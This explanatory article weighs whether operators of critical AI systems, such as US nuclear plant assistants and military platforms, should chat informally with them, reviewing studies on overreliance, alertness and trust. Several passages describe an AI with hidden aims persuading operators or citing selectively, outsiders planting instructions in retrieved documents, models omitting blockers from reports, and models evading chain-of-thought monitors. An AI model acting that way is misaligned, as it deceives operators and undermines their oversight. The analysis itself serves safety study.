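# Should operators of critical AI systems be allowed informal conversation with them?

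## What is informal conversation with a critical AI system, and who has it?

Informal conversation with a critical AI system is free-form talk between the system and its operator that goes beyond what the task requires, such as small talk, open-ended questions and personal remarks. Older industrial software gave its users menus, alarms and fixed commands, which didn't allow for this kind of talk. It became practical with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can take and answer questions on any subject in ordinary language.

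Nuclear plants, factories, airlines, armed forces and AI laboratories may now need to decide whether to allow informal conversation with critical AI systems, because their staff increasingly work with AI by typing or speaking to it. Such conversation may help staff understand the system and the situation they face. It may also lead them to check less, and it gives the system, or someone with influence over its output, a way to manipulate the person overseeing it. How strong each effect is, and in which kinds of work, is largely an empirical question.

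### Terms

A critical AI system is one whose wrong action or advice could cause death, large-scale damage or loss of control over important infrastructure. The definition includes advice because a system that controls no equipment can still do harm if a person follows its bad recommendation. The operator is the person on duty who directs the system, approves its actions or acts on its advice. Examples include a control-room engineer who consults a diagnostic assistant and a laboratory engineer who approves a coding agent's commands. A programmer who only built the assistant is not an operator.

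Task communication is exchange limited to what the task requires, in free or fixed wording. An engineer who casually asks for all earlier failures of a certain feedwater pump is still engaged in task communication. If the same engineer thanks the system for its help last night and asks how it would run the plant, the conversation is informal. Some questions are borderline. An engineer may ask about a neighbouring system that no procedure mentions, out of curiosity or a vague sense that something is off, and any rule against informal conversation has to either allow or prohibit that question.

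Arguments about "chatting with the AI" tend to fail to distinguish four features of conversation. Topic is whether the exchange stays on the task. Form is whether the operator writes free text or picks from fixed choices, and whether the system composes sentences or fills in a template. Tone ranges from neutral to warm, and a warm system might greet the operator by name and praise a good question. Memory is whether the system can draw on earlier conversations, including those from previous shifts.

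These features can vary independently. One system might reply in free text but stay strictly on task, use a flat tone and keep no memory after the shift ends. Another might offer only two buttons, approve and reject, under a cheerful message with the operator's first name in it. A rule can therefore restrict one feature without restricting the others. A plant could ban off-topic talk but permit free wording, or permit any topic but wipe the memory every night. An experiment that makes a chatbot friendlier tests tone and gives no direct evidence about free text, while a fixed-choice design restricts form and may not change tone. Rapport, the sense of ease and mutual understanding that builds up through conversation, probably depends more on tone and memory than on form, though a system that does nothing more than answer well may also build some.

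### The assistant in US nuclear plants

The US nuclear industry is cautious, but it has adopted conversational AI quickly. On 18 August 2026 the start-up Atomic Canyon and three industry groups announced that the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, or NIVA, was available across the US reactor fleet (Axios, *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool*, 2026). According to Austin's *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (2026), presented at a regulator's symposium in March, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations sponsors the project, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) manages it, and the Nuclear Energy Institute and Constellation Energy contribute technical work. Constellation runs 21 reactors and was among the first users.

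World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes the two assistants NIVA began with. The Knowledge Assistant answers plain-language questions from regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports. The Operating Experience Assistant finds records of past events by meaning as well as by keyword, then "lets you chat directly with the results to dig deeper." Both use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search model picks out relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them. Atomic Canyon trained its search models on more than 53 million pages of data from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. According to Nuclear Engineering International, answers include inline citations so that workers can check them against the records.

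NIVA has no access to plant controls. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum as saying that the language models of NIVA and of Nuclearn, another supplier, "report to humans and don't go anywhere near power plant operations." The magazine also reports that nearly all of the 94 US reactors received an offer to bring in AI of some kind during 2026, and that most accepted. A Nuclearn co-founder suggested "ChatGPT for nuclear" as a fair first description of its product, which mostly helps staff search old records and file paperwork.

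The suppliers have made this distinction consistently. Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California, installed an earlier Atomic Canyon tool in 2024. The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025) quotes a plant executive describing the tool as a "copilot" and not a "decision-maker." In the same article, Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, said there was "no way in hell" AI should run a nuclear plant "right now." Eighteen months later, he still expected people to make the operating decisions for a very long time, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026).

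Whether a document search counts as a critical AI system depends on what the reader does with the result. A garbled summary of a corrective procedure, followed at the equipment, could do much more harm than a garbled summary of a licensing guide, which wastes somebody's afternoon. The next part of NIVA, a troubleshooting assistant, fits the definition more clearly. EPRI's March schedule had placed it in the second quarter of 2026, but in August it was still in development, with a pilot due later in the year. Nuclear Engineering International reports that it will lead operators step by step through mechanical and systems problems and suggest likely points of failure, with citations for engineers to verify before they take physical action. The safety case depends mostly on engineers actually doing that verification.

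EPRI is already beta testing a similar tool with its members, a troubleshooting chatbot called TroubleBot (Czeszumska 2026, *AI in Action*). The user types a problem statement and can upload drawings and manuals. The program returns a table of evidence for and against, with the document and page number for each entry. In terms of the four features, the operator writes free text and the system's replies partly follow a template.

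The error rate of such tools is less clear than the publicity implies. Nuclear Engineering International writes that work at Diablo Canyon "proved" that the AI could handle nuclear jargon without dangerous errors, but gives no error count. EPRI's own material is more careful. Austin's slides label every screenshot as unverified output, and Czeszumska reports that in an early test, a separate EPRI tool for decommissioning questions answered 80% of an expert-written test set correctly or partly correctly.

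The separation between the chat window and the plant is a design choice in current products, and other projects bring AI closer to the control room. Halldale Group's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reports that in October 2026 Nuclearn and the simulator maker GSE Solutions announced a plan for AI-assisted operator decision support that draws on simulator data. *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* (Larson, 2026) describes a partnership between Microsoft and the US Department of Energy that uses AI to automate reactor control at national laboratories.

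At present, then, plant staff mainly have task communication in their own words. Neither World Nuclear News nor Nuclear Engineering International reports whether NIVA declines off-topic questions or retains earlier exchanges, so the fleet's position on topic and memory is less clear than its position on controls.

### Military staffs

Defence has moved at least as fast, and there the advice can concern the use of force. US military staffs use the Maven Smart System, a battlefield management platform, to combine and analyse data. More than 100,000 personnel use it, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, September 2026). *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, September 2026) quoted the Pentagon's AI chief as saying it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, according to *US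 Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

Many of these users may work mainly with maps and tables, so the number of users doesn't measure how much conversation takes place. But Palantir, the company that builds Maven, does offer chat. In 2023 it published a demonstration of its Artificial Intelligence Platform in which a military operator types questions to a chat assistant about nearby enemy units, then asks it for courses of action. This staged vendor example is weaker evidence than a record of use would be.

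Smaller tools are spreading as well. Vincent (2026) reported in November, in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, that technical experts sat with the staff of US Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies, and prototyped dozens of apps during the Iran war. The article's summary calls some of them AI bots, a term that covers both chat assistants and programs that run with little human input. Building tools this quickly during a war leaves little time to study how a tool's tone or form affects the user.

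### Measuring reliance

Whether conversation helps or harms an operator should show in which outputs the operator accepts and rejects. Trust calibration is the match between how far an operator relies on a system and how reliable the system is. It can fail through overreliance, which is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the operator accepts, or underreliance, which is the share of its right outputs that the operator rejects. Both depend on scrutiny, which is how carefully the operator checks an output before acting on it. Scrutiny is better judged from behaviour than from questionnaires, because an operator can claim to be very sceptical and still approve everything.

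In an invented example, a system gives an operator 100 recommendations, 90 right and 10 wrong. The operator accepts 88 of the right ones and 7 of the wrong ones. Overreliance is 7 out of 10, or 70%, and underreliance is 2 out of 90, or 2.2%. If an error is either accepting a wrong recommendation or rejecting a right one, the operator makes 9 errors, compared with 10 for an operator who accepts everything unread.

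The operator's checking has reduced the number of errors by only one, because the operator caught three bad recommendations but rejected two good ones. This count treats both kinds of error as equally harmful, which they seldom are. If a wrong acceptance wrecks a turbine and a needless rejection loses an hour, preventing three wrong acceptances is well worth two needless rejections. In general, this operator's checking does more good than harm as long as a needless rejection is less than one and a half times as harmful as a wrong acceptance.

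The table sets this operator beside some alternatives, all facing the same 100 recommendations.

| Operator | Wrong ones accepted (of 10) | Right ones rejected (of 90) | Overreliance | Underreliance | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 10 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 10 |
| The operator in the example | 7 | 2 | 70% | 2.2% | 9 |
| Accepts 90 at random (average result) | 9 | 9 | 90% | 10% | 18 |
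| Same operator, checking less | 9 | 2 | 90% | 2.2% | 11 |
| Same operator, understanding more | 4 | 2 | 40% | 2.2% | 6 |

The random operator accepts 90% of the output of a system that is right 90% of the time. This operator is perfectly calibrated if only the overall rates are compared, but makes twice as many errors as the operator in the example. Calibration is useful only if it holds case by case, with more doubt where the system is more likely to be wrong. An overall acceptance rate cannot show whether it does.

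The last two rows illustrate the dispute over conversation. If friendly talk makes the operator check less, so that nine of the ten wrong recommendations get through, the total rises to 11, which is worse than having no human check. If open questioning instead shows the operator where the system tends to fail, and only four get through, the total falls to 6. Both effects are plausible, and could occur in the same operator in different weeks.

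Field data are rarely enough to show how often operators accept wrong recommendations, because a good system makes few of them. If operators accept seven out of ten wrong recommendations, that is statistically compatible with a true overreliance rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. A system that is right 99% of the time would have to make about a thousand recommendations to produce ten wrong ones, and someone would then have to identify them. Researchers can get around this by planting errors, but the setting then differs from ordinary work.

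### Error, hidden aims and outsiders

The example doesn't include the reason a recommendation was wrong, which affects what conversation can do about it. In the simplest case, the system misreads a record or lacks a relevant fact, and nothing selects the mistake for its effect on the operator. Careful checking and experience of where the system tends to fail both help with such mistakes.

If training has given the system aims of its own, meaning a tendency to steer towards outcomes that its developers and operators did not choose, it may fit its output to whatever gets a person to agree. A good track record is then much less reassuring, since the system could be accurate in every routine matter and mislead only where its aims are at stake. The 70% in the example is a rate for ordinary mistakes, and would probably understate how often a recommendation built to persuade is accepted.

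An outsider may also speak to the operator through the system, by stealing an account, tampering with the model or planting instructions in a document that the system later retrieves. A familiar tool then becomes a means of social engineering, which is deceiving or pressuring people into breaking security rules. Planting instructions is harder with NIVA because it draws largely on records that industry bodies and the regulator maintain. TroubleBot also accepts files from its users, which gives an attacker another possible way in.

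Inline citations, the main safeguard in the nuclear assistants, protect against some of these dangers better than others. They work best against error, because anyone who opens the original can see that a procedure was misread. They can backfire against an outsider, because if the attacker wrote the cited document, an engineer who opens it will find the false claim confirmed. A system with aims of its own could cite only genuine records and leave out the one that would have changed the engineer's mind.

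## What do operators gain by talking freely with the system?

Advocates of open conversation with critical AI systems can argue that it may give operators quicker access to information, build a shared understanding of the situation, keep idle operators alert, and reveal when the system is behaving oddly. Experiments partly support the claims about access and alertness. The claim about shared understanding rests mainly on a theory of how people talk to each other. Recent findings from AI developers and testers count against relying on conversation to reveal odd behaviour.

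Most of the benefits that experiments have found come from letting people talk about the task in their own words, or simply from requiring them to speak. These benefits are good reasons to give operators more than menus, but much weaker reasons to permit small talk and personal remarks.

### Quicker access to information

A manager who wants to know on which day a factory's consumption was lowest can search a dashboard or ask a chatbot. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*. They gave each of 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries either a dashboard of charts and filters or a chatbot running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Both tools drew on the same year of synthetic machine signals, alarms and maintenance records.

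Each manager did three tasks in a fixed order. The first and simplest was to find the day with the lowest consumption, and the later ones required managers to find and combine more information. After each task, the managers rated their mental workload on a standard questionnaire. The table gives the average results, with scores as a share of the maximum.

| Task | Score with chat | Score with dashboard | Time with chat | Time with dashboard |
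|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 93% | 86% | 81 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Middle | 87% | 83% | 209 seconds | 181 seconds |
| Hardest | 47% | 50% | 380 seconds | 339 seconds |

Chat users finished the simplest task in about a third less time. On the other two tasks they were slower on average, though chance could explain those differences. Managers found chat less demanding on all three tasks, but the difference in workload on the hardest task was less than half that on the simplest.

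Chat did not consistently improve accuracy. Across the tasks, scores were 2.6 percentage points higher with chat than with the dashboard, but the margin of error runs from 1.2 points lower to 6.4 points higher. A supplementary analysis found no reliable difference on any single task, including the simplest, where the lead looks larger. Managers who rated their own data skills as low scored about 12 points higher with chat. That might matter for less experienced staff, but the main planned test did not show that data skills changed the effect of chat.

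Some of the chat users' speed may have come from receiving the task as a well-written paragraph, which operators seldom get with a real problem. Of the 64 chat users, 29 pasted some or all of the task's wording into the chat, and they finished about a minute faster on average than the other 35.

Figliè and colleagues suggest that chat's format limits what it can do. A dashboard keeps many values in view at once, so the user can compare them and see where a conclusion came from. A chat presents text in sequence, so the user has to remember earlier replies or scroll back to them. A newer model would probably do better on the hardest task, but its text would still arrive in sequence. The scores on the harder tasks also need some caution, because those tasks had more than one defensible answer and the researchers marked them against their own key.

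The managers didn't treat chat as sufficient. They were no more willing to act on the chatbot's output alone than dashboard users were to act on the dashboard alone, but they were more willing to rely on their tool once they had checked it against another one. These answers are stated intentions, so they don't measure overreliance.

Searching plant records, as nuclear staff now do with NIVA, is often close to the simplest task, and free wording probably saves time there. Troubleshooting a developing fault seems closer to the hardest, and an operator doing it would want charts beside the chat window. Figliè and colleagues recommend this kind of combination, although they didn't test it.

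### Shared understanding

Fast retrieval helps an operator who already knows what to ask. A harder case is when the operator and the system have different pictures of the plant and neither can see the other's. Psychologists call what the parties to a conversation share their "common ground," which Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, define as mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions. Their example is a piano duet. The players have to agree on the piece and keep adjusting to each other's tempo and loudness, so they must update their common ground "moment by moment."

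Clark and Brennan call the process of building common ground "grounding", and it works in small steps. One person presents a statement or question, and the other gives some evidence of having understood it, such as an acknowledgement, a paraphrase or a reply that fits. The two treat the matter as shared only after that evidence is given. If it is missing or wrong, they repair the misunderstanding.

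How much evidence people need that they have understood each other depends on their purpose. Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* describes two people who arrange by email to meet at a restaurant. They may exchange several more messages, or one may telephone, before both are satisfied that they have a plan. Two people about to isolate a steam line should presumably want much more evidence.

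Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) applied these ideas to machines in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*. They watched an Army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether a certain staff member had noticed it, so he called that person to check. The display showed everyone the event but gave the commander no evidence that anyone had noticed it.

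Automation can leave people out in a more dangerous way, by hiding a problem as it grows. When ice builds up on one wing of an aircraft, the automatic controls can compensate for the uneven lift without alerting the crew. The crew may find out only when the controls are near their limit, and then have to take over unprepared. The usual remedy is an alarm at a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues point out that such alarms tend to go off too early or too late.

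Open-ended questions offer another remedy. Suppose an AI system recommends keeping a cooling pump in service. The operator asks which reading the advice depends on most, and the system names a vibration sensor on the motor. The operator then asks whether anything about the pump looks unusual, even if it hasn't set off an alarm. The system answers that the vibration reading hasn't changed in six hours, while readings from the neighbouring pumps fluctuate constantly. The sensor may be stuck. No alarm has gone off, because the value is within its normal range, and no menu lists suspiciously steady readings, because the designers never thought of them.

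The recommendation depended on the assumption that the sensor worked, which the operator might have questioned if it had been visible. The operator uncovered it by asking two questions, and can now send someone to look at the pump. Engineers could later add a check for steady readings to the ordinary alarms. Free questions are therefore most valuable for problems that the designers have not yet met, and once somebody has asked them, fixed tools can provide some of the same value.

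Both questions were about the pump, so a ban on small talk would not necessarily have blocked either, but a rule limiting operators to the questions in a procedure would have blocked the second.

The theory may not carry over well from people to AI systems. Between people, a good paraphrase is fairly strong evidence of understanding, because someone who hasn't understood will usually struggle to produce one. It is weaker evidence from a language model, which can fluently paraphrase almost anything. Klein and colleagues also warn that people often guess what a teammate is thinking by consulting their own thoughts, which doesn't usually work with machines. After a conversation, an operator may feel that the system makes sense without being any better at predicting its mistakes.

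Klein and colleagues say teamwork rests on a "Basic Compact", a mostly tacit agreement to work towards shared goals and to signal when one can no longer do one's part. In 2004 they judged that no existing or foreseeable automation could fully enter into such an agreement. Current models converse far better than anything available then, but the evidence is mixed on whether they reliably signal trouble.

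A text chat, unlike speech, leaves a record that both shifts can reread. But the system doesn't share the operator's surroundings. If a technician has just opened a panel, that information reaches the system only if somebody types it in or a sensor detects it. The operator and the system also build up common ground over time. If the plant wipes the system's memory every night, the morning operator has to rebuild what the night operator established, or someone has to write it into a handover note.

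Operators can also coordinate with the system in other ways, and conversation takes time they may not have in an emergency. Klein and colleagues observe that bureaucracies with high staff turnover use explicit procedures to make up for the lack of shared experience. In the Army exercise, a button for acknowledging the event would have spared the commander a call. The argument for open-ended questions is strongest where procedures give little guidance, such as when a fault has no precedent.

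### Alertness

Operators of automated equipment can spend hours watching a system without having to intervene. Researchers call the resulting drowsiness and loss of vigilance passive fatigue. Most experiments on whether talking to a machine relieves this fatigue have used drivers, whose lapses show up in their steering.

In *Driven to Discussion*, Large, Burnett and colleagues (2018) had 23 people complete two half-hour afternoon drives in a simulator, following a car at a constant 68 mph along a nearly empty motorway. On one drive, a digital assistant called Vid talked with them about topics such as their calendar, their shopping and the traffic. Vid was a hidden professional actor speaking in a slightly mechanical voice.

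Drivers kept a steadier position in their lane with Vid and rated themselves less sleepy afterwards, at 2.9 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.9 after driving alone. When a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked car, drivers who had been talking to Vid lifted their foot from the accelerator before reaching the car, while the others on average did so only after passing it. Nobody was talking at that moment because the researchers had faked a lost signal beforehand. But too few drivers met the hazard in each condition for a statistical test. Heart-rate variability and blinking showed no difference, and drivers reported being less happy with Vid than without.

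Later studies of automated driving replaced the actor with software. In *Small Talk, Big Impact?*, Cockram, Yu and colleagues (2025) took 40 people round a test track in a prototype self-driving car, with a safety driver beside them. After several monotonous laps, a voice agent running on GPT-4 talked with 25 of them for two minutes, while the other 15 rode on without it. Afterwards, the group that talked was less sleepy than before the conversation and less sleepy than the silent group.

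The second rating came only about a minute after the conversation ended, and Cockram and colleagues leave open how long the effect lasts. They also didn't analyse whether the people who had talked were better at taking control of the car. But they cite an earlier simulator experiment, reported in Mahajan, Large and colleagues' *Exploring the benefits of conversing with a digital voice assistant* (2021), in which drivers with an assistant were 39% more likely to take control successfully.

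People writing a rule on informal conversation need to know whether its benefits depend on small talk. *How Simple Prompts Can Make Partially Automated Cars Safer* (Shipman, 2025) describes an experiment by Xiaolu Bai and Jing Feng in which 24 drivers of a partly automated car in a simulator were asked about the drive, such as whether the speed limit was still 55 mph, or about daily life, such as whether they had eaten breakfast. They took over the car most promptly when the questions were about driving, less promptly when they were about daily life, and least promptly when there were no questions.

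Bai and Feng then repeated the experiment with 24 other drivers, who could earn money by solving anagrams on their phones. Performance was worse throughout, and the questions made almost no difference. An assistant's questions may rouse a bored operator, but they seem to help little when the operator is distracted by something more absorbing.

Cockram and colleagues also kept their agent close to the task, despite the title of their paper. It asked drivers what they could see around them and whether they had noticed any wildlife near the track. One driver complained that it wouldn't discuss US politics. Some found it boring but still thought it woke them up.

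The exchange may not have to be a conversation to help. *Effects of Adopting Voice Assistants Countermeasures on Alerting Drowsy Drivers Across Age* (Zhang, Carsten and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 male drivers in a simulator over five weeks, using poems as the spoken material. The drivers' average sleepiness rating was 8.0 with no assistant, 6.3 when they repeated what they heard and 5.3 when they answered questions. Repeating lines of poetry helped even though it builds little rapport. *Exploring the effectiveness of a digital voice assistant to maintain driver alertness* (Mahajan, Large and colleagues, 2021), another simulator experiment, found that drivers who talked little with the assistant were about as alert as those who talked more, although the more talkative group resumed steering faster.

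Cockram and colleagues think their findings extend to aviation, rail and control rooms. This is plausible for a quiet night shift, where operators also have too little to do. Large and colleagues cite research on long-haul flights in which a lack of conversation between pilots predicted falling alertness. Conversation could be a nuisance or a hazard on a busy shift. Several drivers in Cockram and colleagues' study were already alert because they distrusted the car, and they found the agent distracting.

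This research doesn't show that operators need to chat with the system they supervise. The drivers in Large and colleagues' study steered the car themselves, and the agent in Cockram and colleagues' study ran on a phone, separately from the driving software. Plant operators could get much the same benefit from talking with a colleague, or with a simple program that asks about trends on the displays and has no part in running the equipment. Either option would avoid giving the critical system a social channel to its operators.

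These studies measured sleepiness, steering and takeovers, so they don't show whether a driver who has just had a chat is more likely to catch bad advice.

### Noticing odd behaviour

An operator who talks with a system every day learns what its normal replies look like, and might notice if they became vague or contradicted earlier ones. Similar reasoning supports having prison officers talk with prisoners, who may give early warning of trouble. No one seems to have tested this claim directly for AI systems. Researchers would need to plant a fault in a system and compare how soon operators noticed it with and without free conversation. The available evidence is indirect and concerns how fully a model's text reflects what the model has done.

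OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) compares two new models with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Such an omission could easily mislead an operator, because a diagnosis made without the maintenance log may read exactly like one made with it.

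OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, greatly reduced these omissions. This suggests that asking helps, and an operator who regularly asked whether anything had blocked the work would probably catch some of them. But a standing instruction or a required field in the system's report can include the same question every time, even when the operator isn't curious enough to ask it.

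Developers also monitor a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering, but these notes are becoming a weaker guide to its reasoning. In September 2026 the AI news outlet Transformer reported that, in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any reasoning, mathematics problems that would take a human expert about half an hour. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* (2026) acknowledges that models of this class could evade the company's chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. That finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them.

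The same document reports that GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety and security restrictions. Behaviour seems to have improved while one of the main ways of checking it got worse. AISI researchers had expected such difficulties. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes the trend across leading models and concludes that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

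Operators will often see only the system's replies, not the notes it writes while working. When an operator asks why the system recommended something, the model writes a new explanation, which may not match the process that produced the recommendation. If the notes are an incomplete record of that process, an explanation written afterwards deserves no more trust than they do. It can still give the operator something to check, such as the reading from a sensor it names.

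Strange or inconsistent answers may well reveal an ordinary fault, but a system with aims of its own, or an outsider speaking through it, could keep the conversation normal. An operator who took this as a sign that nothing was wrong would then be worse off than one who had never chatted with the system.

Even so, industrial staff describe a difficulty that asking the system open questions could ease. In *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) interviewed 18 people who help protect such systems, which run processes like electricity distribution and water treatment. AI can detect signs of an attack and raise an alarm, but the practitioners often struggled with the next steps, such as working out what the alarm meant. Barriers to adopting AI included limited data and low trust in vendors' technology. Fung and colleagues propose AI tools that help with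 diagnosis, and interactive pilot projects that let practitioners see how a model works before they depend on it.

Open questions suit diagnosis because the operator doesn't know in advance what to look for. But diagnosis also tends to involve comparing many pieces of evidence, and chat lost its advantage over the dashboard as tasks required more of this comparison. During an attack, the intruder may also have altered the data the assistant uses to answer. An assistant that explains alarms should therefore show the raw readings and the alarm rule beside its reply, and the operator should be able to confirm the readings without relying on the same network, for example by checking a gauge on the equipment.

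## Does a conversational form or a friendly tone make people check less?

People seem to accept more wrong advice when a language model explains it in conversation. The main evidence is one experiment on loan applications. The evidence on friendly tone is weaker, and two recent experiments by the same team appear to conflict. Training a model to sound warm may also make its answers less accurate, although researchers dispute how much of the lost accuracy comes from warmth itself.

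Most of these experiments used members of the public in a single session, so they are better evidence that an effect can occur than of how large it would be in a control room.

### Explanations in conversation

An AI system that advises on loans can show its reasons as charts or explain them in a chat. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared the two formats in a study of 306 online participants. (XAI, or explainable AI, is a set of methods for showing how a system reached its output.) Each participant judged ten loan applications, first alone and then after seeing the AI's advice, which was right 70% of the time.

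Everyone received the same advice, but the explanations differed between five groups. One group got none. Another got a dashboard offering five kinds of explanation, such as a chart of the facts that most affected the advice and the smallest change that would have reversed it. Two groups got those explanations from a simple chatbot, choosing their questions from buttons and menus. For one of these groups, the chatbot also steered people towards the facts they had called most important in their first judgement. The last group could type any question to an assistant running on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, which fetched the explanations and rephrased them.

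He and colleagues measured how often people kept a right first answer when the advice was wrong, and how often they switched from a wrong first answer when the advice was right. The table gives both rates, along with overreliance, which He and colleagues don't report but which can be calculated from their averages. With two possible answers and 30% of the advice wrong, overreliance is the agreement rate minus the accuracy rate plus 0.3, all divided by 0.6. For the group without explanations, that is (0.74 − 0.62 + 0.3) / 0.6, or 70%.

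| Explanation | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Switched from a wrong answer to right advice | Overreliance (approximate) | Correct final decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 35% | 70% | 62% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 85% | 65% | 34 minutes |
| Chat with buttons | 23% | 60% | 87% | 67% | 52 minutes |
| Chat with buttons and steering | 26% | 52% | 85% | 64% | 45 minutes |
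| Free chat with GPT-4 | 11% | 48% | 93% | 63% | 62 minutes |

Adding explanations increased overreliance the most, and putting them into a chat with buttons made little further difference. People who chatted freely with GPT-4 kept their right answers much less often than people with the dashboard, and this gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between GPT-4 and the chat with buttons was smaller and not statistically significant. Unlike in the button groups, people using GPT-4 typed freely and the system composed its replies, so the experiment can't show which of these two differences mattered.

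The GPT-4 group switched to right advice only about as often as the dashboard group, and final accuracy did not reliably differ between any of the groups. Every group was less accurate than the AI, which was right 70% of the time, so a participant who accepted all the advice would have beaten the average. For these participants, deferring to the AI was reasonable overall, and the gain from accepting right advice roughly offset the harm from accepting wrong advice. That tradeoff would be bad in a plant where accepting wrong advice does far more harm than needlessly rejecting right advice.

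The GPT-4 result is exploratory because He and colleagues added that group after registering their hypotheses and planned comparisons. Each participant also saw only three pieces of wrong advice, so individual scores are very coarse.

In this experiment, the GPT-4 group spent the most time and accepted the most wrong advice. They took nearly three times as long as people without explanations, although they probably spent part of that time waiting for replies. A supervisor who saw an operator question an assistant for an hour might therefore mistake it for careful checking.

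### The illusion of explanatory depth

He and colleagues also tested understanding by asking participants which three facts had mattered most to their decision and comparing the answers with a ranking of the facts that had most influenced the AI. The GPT-4 group's answers matched this ranking significantly less well than those of the other groups that received explanations.

This test is imperfect, because someone could understand how the AI weighs an applicant's income and still disagree with it. But the GPT-4 group agreed with the AI's conclusions as often as any other group, so they seem to have adopted its answers without understanding its reasons.

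According to the paper's abstract, conversation gave users a better understanding of the system than the dashboard did. But the planned test of that hypothesis didn't support it, and people's ratings of their own understanding didn't reliably differ between the dashboard and the two chats with buttons.

The explanation He and colleagues favour is the "illusion of explanatory depth," psychologists' term for believing that one understands how something works in more detail than one does. In a typical demonstration, people rate their knowledge of how a zip works, try to write out the mechanism, and then lower their rating. An AI's explanation could produce a similar illusion. A participant reads that the applicant's credit history counted most, finds this sensible, and feels able to judge the advice. But the explanation only describes how the system reached its answer, and a wrong answer can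 come with an equally sensible explanation. Fluent wording probably makes the illusion stronger.

He and colleagues inferred the illusion from the high reliance and from the finding that people who felt they understood the system better also tended to rely on it more when it was wrong. A more direct test would be to ask users to predict the system's advice on new cases, then compare their success with their confidence.

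The loan participants had nothing outside the interface to check the advice against. An engineer using one of the nuclear assistants can open the cited procedure or read a gauge. An explanation that leads the engineer to do so may well improve scrutiny. The risk is greatest when reading the explanation feels like checking the advice.

All the conversation in this experiment was about the loan task, so a rule against small talk would not have changed the effect.

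### Small talk as a way to win trust

The idea that a machine could win trust through small talk predates large language models. *Relational Agents* (Bickmore and Cassell, 2001) described REA, a life-sized animated estate agent on a projection screen at the MIT Media Lab, which talked with visitors to find out what kind of home they wanted. Questions about money can feel intrusive from a stranger, so the software kept a running estimate of its closeness to the user and set a minimum closeness for each topic. If the estimate was too low for a question about finance, REA could first chat about the weather or the laboratory.

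Bickmore and Cassell reasoned that small talk lets people find common ground, show appreciation of each other and gradually test whether the other person is dependable. Small talk between people may provide some evidence of dependability, but REA's provided very little, because after many of its remarks the software continued as soon as it detected a reply, regardless of what the user said.

Small talk still affected trust among extroverted users. *Negotiated Collusion*, Cassell and Bickmore's longer account, also reports effects on how knowledgeable and credible users found the agent, at least for people with particular personality traits. Talking about the weather doesn't make a system more knowledgeable about property, so these users' impressions changed even though the system hadn't. Cassell and Bickmore recognised the problem in another article, writing that in making technology actually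 trustworthy, "your morals can really be your only guide."

These experiments measured people's impressions of an agent that mostly asked questions. They give a reason to suspect that small talk reduces scrutiny, but they did not test whether users checked REA's advice less.

### Warm and neutral chatbots

Language models let researchers change the tone of an answer while keeping its content nearly the same. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, did this with 199 people who answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were wrong. Some participants saw neutral answers, while others saw the same answers with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly offer to explore the topic further. Everyone could look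 elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

Tone had no detectable effect on whether people checked. Personal habit mattered much more. 82 participants consulted ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 consulted them for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check.

Warmth did seem to affect which answers people accepted. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds of people agreeing with it were about twice as high if it was warm (log-odds coefficient 0.72, p = 0.030). Someone who would otherwise accept half the wrong answers would accept about two-thirds of them.

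Yazan and colleagues emphasise this effect on wrong answers, but the estimate for right answers was almost as large (0.66, p = 0.057). Only the result for wrong answers is statistically significant, but both are close to the usual threshold, so this is no evidence that the two effects differ. With all answers combined, the estimate was 0.47 (p = 0.077). If warmth had any effect, it probably made people a little more inclined to agree with answers in general, right or wrong, which would raise overreliance and lower underreliance.

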